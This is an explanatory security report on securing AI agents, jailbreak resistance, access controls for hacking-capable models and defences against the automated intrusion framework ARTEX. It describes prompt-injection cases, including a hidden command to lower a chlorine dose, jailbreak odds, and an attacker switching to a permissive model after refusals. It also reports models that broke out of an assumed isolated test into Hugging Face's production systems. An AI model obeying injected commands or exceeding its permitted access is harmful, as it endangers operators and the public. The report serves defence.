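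The guidance contains about a hundred recommendations, arranged by stage. Designers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a register of agents, and block any agent that isn't on it. They should split work between agents with different functions and build in points where a person can watch, interrupt or undo what an agent does.

Developers should test the agent before release by attacking it in a sealed-off environment. They should restrict it to approved versions of approved tools and make sure it can't change its own permissions. The agencies also suggest separate roles, including a "Reader" and an "Actuator". This helps against prompt injection because the agent that reads untrusted text doesn't need the ability to act. The separation fails if the Actuator follows every instruction in the Reader's summary.

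At deployment, the organisation should give the agent little access and add more only as it proves reliable. The agent should stop and ask a person when it is unsure, and should have no way to alter its own logs. Staff should monitor its tool use as well as its answers, and issue credentials for sensitive actions only when needed. They should also check permissions at every request, because an agent checked only at startup might keep rights it should have lost. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on live monitoring and on being able to halt an agent.

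The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before it is taken, and the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions qualify. Someone who gets 200 requests in a shift will soon click "approve" by habit, which Kate compared to accepting terms and conditions unread. Approval works better when requests are rare and the screen shows the exact action, with details taken from the system that will carry it out. If the agent writes the explanation, an attacker who controls the agent can choose what the approver reads.

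This is sound advice, but there is little evidence about how well the measures work together. The agencies say that gaps in today's tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Specialists also think the permissions problem needs more work. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what mattered most, and better permission frameworks for agents came third. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents.

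### The European standard, and what outsiders can check

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, sets out 13 principles covering the whole life of an AI system. The first four, on design, cover training staff, building for security, analysing threats and keeping humans responsible. The next five, on development, require organisations to list and protect their assets, secure their infrastructure and suppliers, document data and models, and test before release. The last four cover informing users, issuing updates, monitoring behaviour and securely deleting old models and data.

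The standard separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). For example, it requires security testing before release but only recommends using independent testers. The standard is also voluntary in itself. Estonia's catalogue entry for it, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind it. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text, but adoption doesn't oblige any company to follow it.

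Both documents are specifications, so the assessor still has to check whether a given organisation has done what they describe, and can do some of that checking from outside the organisation.

| Step | Where it appears | What an outsider can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy for reporting flaws | ETSI, required | Read it, and see how quickly the company answers a report | Whether repairs are thorough |
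| Release hashes of model components given to others | ETSI, required | Calculate the hash of a downloaded file and compare | Whether the model was clean to begin with |
| Tell users about limitations and coming model updates | ETSI, required | Read the notices as a customer | What the company left out |
| Record the source and date of public training data | ETSI, required in part | Ask for the records, which the developer may refuse | Whether poison got through |
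| Use independent security testers | ETSI, recommended | Ask who they were and what they were allowed to attack | What a stronger attacker would find |
| Give agents the least access they need | Both | With the operator's consent, try forbidden actions from the agent's account | Whether access has widened since |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Joint guidance | With consent, watch real approvals and count refusals | Whether staff stay alert on a bad night |
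| Keep logs and watch for odd behaviour | Both | With consent, stage an incident and see who notices | Whether a patient intruder would show up |

Only the first three rows need no cooperation, and they are weak evidence of whether a system would withstand an attack. The training-data records are still worth asking for. ETSI includes them because developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and a list of web addresses and dates at least lets them check whether their model learned from a page that someone has reported. ETSI has also published a companion document on assessing conformity, so an operator can ask a supplier for a conformity assessment. A supplier that has never been assessed may still be secure, but its customers would have to rely on its own assurances.

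### An assistant in a water company

Suppose a water company wants an AI assistant for its night shift. When an alarm goes off, the assistant should explain it in plain language, look it up in the manual and suggest what to check. It may read alarms but not change settings.

The simplest design would give the assistant an engineer's account on the control system and an instruction not to change anything. An attacker could then email the company a fake service bulletin containing a hidden command to lower the chlorine dose. If the assistant read the bulletin while looking up an alarm and followed the command, the dose would drop, because the account has permission to change it.

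In a safer design, the control system sends a copy of its alarms to a separate server through a link that carries data only outwards. The assistant reads that copy and has no account on the control system and no route to the industrial controllers, so the hidden command cannot reach them. The one-way link also protects the controllers if the model has a backdoor, and even after an attack like the one on LiteLLM, in which the malicious code runs on the server itself and is not limited by the assistant's permissions. That code could still steal data and keys from the server, so the company should block the server's internet connections except to the services it needs, and store no other system's passwords there.

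The assistant can still mislead people. The fake bulletin might cause it to tell an operator that a low-chlorine alarm is a known sensor fault and can be ignored. Permission settings can't prevent this, because giving advice is the assistant's job. The company should therefore keep the original alarm on screen beside the explanation and give the assistant no power to silence or hide alarms. It should also accept documents only from suppliers it has checked, and have operators confirm a suspected sensor fault with a second instrument. Under a strict reading of the joint guidance, explaining safety alarms might not count as a low-risk task, and a printed list of alarms and responses might replace most of what the assistant does.

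After a few good months, managers may want the assistant to adjust pump speeds too. They could let it propose changes for an operator to enter by hand on the existing control screen. This is slower than an "approve" button, but the operator sees the current value and the safe range from the control system itself, and the link still carries data only outwards.

A regulator could test the main safeguard in an afternoon without knowing anything about language models. With the company's permission, an engineer would sit at the assistant's server and try to change a harmless test setting using every credential stored there. Every attempt should fail, and someone in the control room should notice that an attempt was made.

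## Limiting who can use AI models that can break into networks

An attacker who can open a customer account doesn't need to steal a model or hijack someone else's account. The operators behind GTG-1002 and the Taiwan campaign got help from AI models by presenting their attacks as authorised tests. The lie was plausible because real security testers ask for the same things. To prove that a flaw needs repairing, testers often have to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The developer therefore can't tell much about a request's purpose from its wording, and also has to consider who is asking.

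### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level at which its own rules require the strongest protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach that level. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

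OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes trials in which experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

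An outside laboratory, Irregular, got more modest results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. That limit has been less reassuring since December, when the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had broken through Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network. OpenAI's safeguards determine how much of the capability measured in all these trials an ordinary customer can use.

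### The layers around the model

The innermost layer is training. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse prohibited hacking requests, including disguised ones. It has also trained Astra to have a stricter setting, in which the model refuses most work that could be used for either attack or defence. OpenAI turns this setting on for accounts it considers risky.

Next, a fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking or biology and passes them to a slower model, which decides whether to block the answer. In higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor Astra's internal activity as it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the answer pauses until a second check clears or blocks it.

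Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets the ones on Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". Someone who disguises a request may get help with work just inside the blocked area, but that work is usually routine. The drawback for legitimate programmers is that the system sends their blocked requests to an older, weaker model.

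Refusals and classifiers work less well against an attacker who divides the job into harmless-looking pieces, as the GTG-1002 operators did. OpenAI therefore also looks for patterns across an account, such as repeated attempts to combine exploits. It can then monitor the account more closely, block its requests more strictly, suspend it or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can label their traffic by user, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the others.

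### What an 8.5 percent failure rate means

A jailbreak is a way of wording or staging a request so that a model gives help it should refuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Attacker programs had written these prompts to fool earlier models, so Sol was bound to score poorly. Astra's result is somewhat more convincing because half the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra.

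About one attempt in 12 against Astra still succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries and a 90 percent chance in 26. Against Sol, five tries would be enough for a 90 percent chance. Needing about five times as many tries is a real improvement, but it is a small obstacle for an attacker whose software can send 26 requests in a minute.

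The real odds could be higher or lower than this. Repeating a prompt that failed may never work, while an attacker who studies each refusal may improve quickly. An attacker who finds a reusable jailbreak can apply it to every step of an intrusion.

The 91.5 percent figure also applies to the model alone, without its classifiers. If the classifiers stopped nine in ten of the requests that got past the model, an attacker would need about 270 tries for a 90 percent chance of getting at least one through. An account that makes 270 suspicious requests is much easier to notice. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the classifiers, and an attacker can spread the attempts over many fake accounts, as in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described.

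OpenAI also tested the layers together. Its automated attackers found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company says it has put countermeasures in place. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that both got around the model's rules and left its hacking ability intact. This is decent evidence that the safeguards would stop ordinary criminals, but weaker evidence that they would stop a state, which can keep trying for months after the testers' contracts end. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer today, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic aims to make such a jailbreak hard to find and to shut it down quickly, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for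 30 days so that it can investigate.

### Daybreak and the vetted defender

Strict safeguards also block the people who repair systems. Many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded with a vetted-access programme called Daybreak. Anthropic's similar programme, Project Glasswing, gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models.

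OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) sets out two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with looser safeguards, for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking repairs. Daybreak Red gives models specially trained for hacking to people whose authorised work includes writing exploits or attacking a client's systems. Applicants must verify their identity, accept limits on use and make legal declarations about their work. OpenAI monitors them, and since 1 September 2026 it has required individual members to log in with hardware keys. When Astra came out, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced hacking work, and Blue members were to get access later.

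What Astra will do depends heavily on the user's access tier. With an ordinary account, it completes 2.4 percent of requests for an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, compared with 92 percent with Blue. For simulated attacks on an organisation's defences, it completes 7.4 percent with an ordinary account and 76.9 percent with Blue. Even with Blue, Astra fully completes only 3.5 percent of the most sensitive requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model available in August, completed 95 percent of these.

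This safeguard depends heavily on the identity check, and attackers have reason to steal a vetted account. Hardware keys make accounts harder to steal remotely, but they don't help if the person who passed the check was an impostor, like the North Korean programmers who got jobs at American companies. OpenAI includes compromised trusted users among the threats it plans for. An assessor should ask how often OpenAI rechecks trusted users and how quickly an employer can cancel the access of someone who leaves.

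Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from going beyond its instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test, had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, rather than a model "going rogue". A Daybreak member could make the same mistake, so OpenAI advises members to work in isolated environments and specify which systems the model may access.

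### Stolen keys and resold access

Attackers can also use someone else's account. Many companies run AI models through a cloud provider, and anyone who obtains their access keys can run those models at their expense. The security company Sysdig identified this practice in May 2024 and called it LLMjacking. The Cloud Security Alliance now considers it the main motive for stealing credentials from Amazon cloud accounts that run AI.

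Credentials are sometimes easy to find. In November 2025, intruders found working ones in publicly accessible storage, gained administrator rights in under ten minutes, and then used the victim's AI models, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*. Thieves also resell such access on Telegram and Discord as cheap chatbot subscriptions. Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims* links one operation to more than 35,000 attack sessions, though many of the buyers may only have wanted a cheap chatbot.

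A stolen key defeats the identity check, because the developer or cloud provider sees an established customer, although the model can still refuse requests. If the provider bans the account, the victim loses its service and the thief moves on to another key. The safeguard therefore depends partly on cloud customers, who can keep keys out of public storage, make them expire quickly, log every use of a model and set an alarm for unusual spending. Sysdig has seen costs approach $100,000 a day, which such an alarm should catch, but a spy who needs help with one intrusion might spend too little to trigger it.

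### The US order of June 2026

Governments can also restrict access. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent a letter ordering Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals in or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model rather than shipments of chips or weights.

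A report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards prompted the government's decision. Accounts differ on how serious the bypass was. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that it exposed unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing exploits. Anthropic said the bypass had revealed a few simple flaws and one demonstration exploit, and that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down, but the government published no criteria for its decision, so outsiders can't compare its case with Anthropic's.

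On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also raised more false alarms during routine programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion.

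Nationality is a poor test of who is dangerous. The order applied to a British hospital's security team but not to an American criminal, and a foreign spy with a stolen American identity could have passed a nationality check. The order did give Anthropic time to fix one weakness by training a classifier, but Anthropic could have done that without a worldwide shutdown.

### "Covered frontier models"

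Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed a much milder one, Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The agencies must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

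Latham & Watkins (2026) noted that agencies also had until 1 August to design a framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes a 30-day review window. Taking part is voluntary, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or permit for a model.

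A careful developer may find 30 days of government testing useful, but the testing is voluntary, so a careless developer can decline it. The Commerce Department's letter showed that the government can also impose a ban without notice under older export law. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### Models that nobody can switch off

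None of these controls works on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by the 27th. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed it beforehand, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known browser-engine flaws into exploits that run the attacker's code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
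| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The closed models were tested with their safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than the table shows.

The gap in writing exploits is still wide. Astra has since earned full marks on the same 41 flaws, though OpenAI suspects that it had memorized some of them from its training data. The gap in network attacks is closing faster. In March 2026 Britain's NCSC reported that no public model had completed a simulated attack on a company from start to finish, but by late July an open-weight model had done so once. Defenders should therefore plan for freely available models with roughly Astra's abilities during 2027, though the hardest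 exploits may take longer. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is far too large to run on a laptop, but anyone with enough money can rent the hardware.

Distillation may speed up the spread of AI models that can break into networks. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional hearing that distillation transfers a model's abilities to another model without the safeguards. If the second model's developer publishes it, any attacker can use it.

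### Whether restriction helps

The argument for restricting access is that it would give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Meserole, who heads an industry body that includes the largest American developers, wants defenders to get new hacking abilities first for this purpose. OpenAI gives the same reason for Daybreak. Even a six-month lead is valuable, though much less so if defenders don't use it to make repairs.

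Woodward and Rogoyski argue that restricting access can leave allied defenders without tools that their adversaries have anyway. The June order cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning, and the French president said European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where America's ability to deny others its GPS signal led even its allies to build their own systems. They also cite the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which failed because the software was easy to copy.

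The dispute over open-weight models became public in July, when a possible US ban on Chinese models was under discussion. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a ban and shared an open letter. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta but not Anthropic. It concedes that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that more people can find faults in an open model, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models because they sell the chips, cloud services or software used to run them.

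The letter makes a good case against banning models that are already public. A ban wouldn't delete Kimi K3 from a foreign hacker's server, and defenders would be the people most likely to obey it. The letter's case for publishing the next Astra is weaker, because Daybreak can give defenders that model's abilities without giving them to everyone. However, Daybreak works only for defenders whom an American company accepts and whom the US government doesn't later cut off.

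Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations outside the United States negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge. A national health service could use a vetted American model to look for flaws and keep an open-weight one, already tested for the same work, on its own hardware. The open-weight model would probably find fewer flaws, and it should run on an isolated machine because it might carry a hidden backdoor. But the service could keep using it through another shutdown like the one in June.

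## Defending office and cloud networks against automated intrusion

The attackers who broke into Taiwan's government systems in early July 2026 had to assemble their own agentic offensive framework. By the end of that month, anyone could download a ready-made one called ARTEX. Its developer, who goes by Autumn-27, intended it for penetration testing, in which specialists attack an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weak points. The FBI says criminals and state hackers have been using it without permission since at least August.

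### How ARTEX works and who uses it

According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), the operator types a target and an objective into ARTEX in ordinary language. ARTEX splits the objective into smaller tasks and assigns them to specialised agents, which run existing hacking tools, read the results and decide what to try next. The operator can watch and intervene through a web console. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.

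Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, and denied any part in the attacks. By then other people had copies, and modified versions are still spreading, along with a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. Attackers have used one offshoot, AntiFox, to search hacked web servers for database passwords, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*.

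The FBI's alert of 13 November cited more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet. Check Point had counted 1,608, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). Censys, an internet-scanning company, found 1,465, but about 650 of those were in two blocks of identical hosting, which leaves roughly 815 that look like separate installations (Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026)). These figures don't measure the number of attackers, because some consoles may belong to honest testers and a careful attacker would keep the console off the public internet.

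Ten of the consoles that Check Point found were so badly configured that anyone could read their databases. Most of their operators used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, and three had set up American ones. The only refusals Check Point saw came from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator who received them switched to a more permissive Chinese model. The sample is small, but the FBI also found that Chinese models were the most common. It attributed DeepSeek's popularity to its ability, its low price and its lack of visible guardrails when the user calls the work penetration testing. American developers' access controls on their own models do little against these attackers.

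The agents need little supervision, but they make mistakes. In one cryptocurrency campaign, the operator set 292 objectives and then let the agents work unsupervised. They produced 400,791 messages and 230 findings but made no money. Sometimes they mistook a normal server reply for proof that they had stolen money.

Other users had more success with the AI hacking tool ARTEX. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that an attacker who combined it with Claude exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people at South Korean banks. It also reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over the theft of 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, carried out mostly with ARTEX. Microsoft lists six groups that have abused the tool, including China's Salt Typhoon and North Korea's Onyx Sleet.

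Victim counts vary a lot between reports. iAfrica reported that Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, had targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, while The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that it had breached about 140. Both cited the security company CrowdStrike.

### ConnectWise and its 2,250 customers

ConnectWise sells software to firms that run other companies' IT. One of its products, Cloud Backup, copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365. Each customer has its own area of Microsoft 365, called a tenant, which Cloud Backup enters with an application credential, in effect a password for a program. Because no person logs in, Cloud Backup doesn't need a hardware key.

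Microsoft blamed the October attack on Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. From 10 to 14 October the group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. All of its more than 151,000 attempts failed, and automatic lockouts stopped almost 98 percent of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The group got much further with stolen ConnectWise application credentials. Nobody has publicly explained how it obtained them.

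A few hundred is the best-supported figure for tenants the group actually entered. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI's alert described a compromise that "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers' tenants. But Microsoft had said only that the group tried to sign in to that many, and the FBI wrote of "attempted authentication" four days after its alert (Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026)). The security company Huntress confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants, then found activity from the attacker's address at almost 1,000, with more than 300 successes. Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that anyone took data (The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026)).

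The speed is better established. In several attacks, Storm-0940 gained administrator-level control of an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

Cancelling the stolen credential didn't end the problem. At one customer, a second ConnectWise application had made itself a global administrator and added new passwords, valid until 2028, to two other programs, one of which belonged to Huntress. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) also reported that customers couldn't restore any data while Cloud Backup was switched off, and that ConnectWise didn't expect to start readmitting them until 26 October. If ransomware had struck during the shutdown, a customer with no other backup couldn't have restored its data until the service returned.

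### The suspected breaches of US agencies

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX against systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* summarises that report and earlier ones. The CIA system was unclassified and used to analyse publicly available information, and a US official told the Associated Press that the problem was resolved. The FBI system was the National Crime Information Center, which police forces use to share warrants and background checks. Investigators have not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive.

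US agencies have not publicly confirmed Chinese involvement, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, called the accusation "politically motivated disinformation". The case against Beijing currently rests on claims by unnamed officials. The use of ARTEX adds almost no evidence, because criminals and several states use it.

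On 30 November CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving agentic offensive frameworks at US federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It gave no number and named no victims.

### How intruders get in

Britain's NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to 31 August 2026. It helped with 337 of them, and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). The year before, it received 1,727 reports, helped with 429 and classed 204 as nationally significant (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025)). Nationally significant incidents fell by about 60 percent, while reports rose slightly. The fall offers little reassurance about ARTEX, because ARTEX was only about a month old when the count ended.

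Among large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a flaw in a remote-access service. These categories are broad, so the high percentage isn't surprising, but defenders can use them to decide where to start. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) adds that even state-linked intruders often used flaws that already had a fix available, and that the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks had not enabled any new class of attack.

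AI agents can find new flaws too. Amazon reconstructed a September campaign against East Asian universities that used agents running on Cairn, a framework similar to ARTEX. The agents came across a medical imaging program and took about 11 minutes to find and exploit a zero-day in its file-upload function. But the campaign also included 16 hours of failed attempts on a database, and the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 login combinations on another server without success (IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes*).

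Attackers now probe newly connected systems so quickly that securing a server a few hours after connecting it may be too late. Amazon runs decoy systems that record attacks. The median time before a new decoy received its first attempt to exploit AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026).

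### Seven measures, in the order an intruder meets them

CISA's alert of 30 November and the NCSC's guidance of 24 November recommend largely the same measures. None of them is new, and each counters a different part of an intrusion.

Reducing the number of exposed systems protects a network at the first stage of an attack, when the agents are looking for a way in. An organisation lists everything that outsiders can reach, then puts as much of it as possible behind a staff login or takes it off the internet. The FBI warns that ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps. For services that have to stay public, the NCSC recommends limits on the rate of requests, challenges that stop bots, and error messages that reveal nothing useful (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat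 From ARTEX-Like Tools*). If an organisation hasn't reduced its exposed systems, an outside scan will usually find a login page that nobody in the IT department recognises.

Patching closes known flaws in systems that attackers can still reach. Few organisations can repair everything at once, so CISA refers them to its Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which, according to MeriTalk, focuses on prioritising security updates by risk. Such directives are compulsory for federal civilian agencies, such as the Agriculture Department, but generally don't apply to intelligence agencies and are only advisory for states and private companies.

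Under a risk-based approach, an organisation repairs a moderate flaw that attackers are already using on a public website before a severe one on an isolated test machine. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, with repair dates for federal agencies. For one flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, the date was 17 July 2026, according to Ankura's *Malware Activity* (2026). An assessor can find gaps quickly by comparing such dates with an organisation's own repair records. However, a directive only specifies what agencies must do, and patching would not have protected ConnectWise's customers from a stolen credential.

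Phishing-resistant authentication makes a stolen or guessed password useless, but only if the organisation turns off older login methods that accept a password alone. CISA therefore wants those methods removed. An assessor can check for them by trying to collect email through an old mail program with only a test account's password. Software that logs in on its own can't use a hardware key that requires a person's touch, so its credentials should expire quickly, and someone should know which programs have them.

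Least privilege, which limits the damage from a captured account, should cover programs too. A backup service has to read a customer's files and write them back during a restoration, but it has no obvious need to appoint administrators. Where nobody applies least privilege to programs, some will be able to change administrator roles without any justification. After the AntiFox attacks, Amazon also advised customers to keep long-lasting keys out of programs' configuration files.

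Segmentation limits which other machines an intruder can reach. In the university campaign, the operator used the hacked imaging server to enter the university's network and sent the agents after more machines there. On a segmented network, that server could have connected only to the few systems it needed. The simplest test of segmentation is to check that a receptionist's computer cannot open the backup server's login page.

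Central logs let defenders notice an intruder at any stage and work out afterwards what happened, though they don't block attacks. CISA advises keeping them on a separate, tamper-protected system and watching for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. AI agents generate a lot of visible activity, which makes them easier to detect. The NCSC also suggests planting fake credentials where no honest user would look, so that any attempt to use one raises an alarm. ConnectWise told customers that it couldn't see into their tenants, so only a customer's own records could show whether an intruder had been there. Without good logs, an organisation can't tell after an attack which files the intruder opened.

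The last measure, a rehearsed response, is meant to stop an intruder who has got past the others. Its success depends mostly on time.

### Three hours against a one-hour decision

Suppose AI agents start probing a company's websites at midnight and need three hours to gain administrator rights. They find an employee's password in an old supplier portal and use it to log in, and the login looks normal at first. The table compares a company where a manager must approve each account suspension with one that has approved suspensions in advance.

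| Time | The intruder | Approval takes an hour | Approval given in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Agents start probing | No alert | No alert |
| 02:10 | They log in as an employee | No alert | No alert |
| 02:15 | The account opens hundreds of folders and tries administrator tools | Alert within seconds; an analyst starts phoning managers | Alert within seconds; software suspends the account and ends its sessions |
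| 03:00 | They would reach administrator rights | They succeed, with the manager still deciding | They have lost the account and must find another way in |
| 03:15 | They would create an account of their own | The company suspends the first account, too late | The analyst is looking for other traces |
| Four days later | | The company repairs the portal | The company repairs the portal |

A faster alert would save only a few seconds here. Repairing the portal in two days instead of four wouldn't help either, though repairing it a week earlier would have prevented the intrusion. During an attack, the company has to decide faster. If the decision takes one hour and the intrusion takes three, the company can stop it in time only if the alert comes within the first two hours.

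Automated attackers can also steal a lot in an hour. An agent that broke into one of Amazon's decoys carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or about 440 an hour. Storm-0940's agents used ConnectWise's credentials to sign in more than 200 times in under four minutes. At that rate, they could have tried all 2,250 tenants in about 45 minutes.

In government, a new detection rule can take weeks to go live because it has to pass a change board, according to Saxton's *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, drawing partly on a private briefing with more than 800 security chiefs, lists slow approvals among the hardest gaps to close. It also mentions response teams that expect one incident and face several at once.

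Automating everything would be a mistake. An attacker loses little by crashing somebody else's server, but a hospital that shuts down its own records system could harm patients. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC therefore advises defenders to start with the lowest-risk actions, which often means using software that advises a person instead of changing a system. He adds that more research is needed to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk.

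Suspending one employee's account for half an hour or disconnecting a single laptop is a reasonable place to start automating containment, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. Cancelling a backup service's credential is riskier, since backups stop until someone restores it. The decision to shut down a whole production system should still rest with a named person on duty who has the authority and can be reached by phone. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) also recommends considering advance approval for defined containment steps, with safeguards and oversight.

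An attacker who triggers automatic suspension on hundreds of accounts can lock the staff out of their own network. The company therefore needs a few emergency administrator accounts that the software can't suspend. These accounts should be protected by hardware keys, and an alarm should go off whenever anyone uses one of the accounts.

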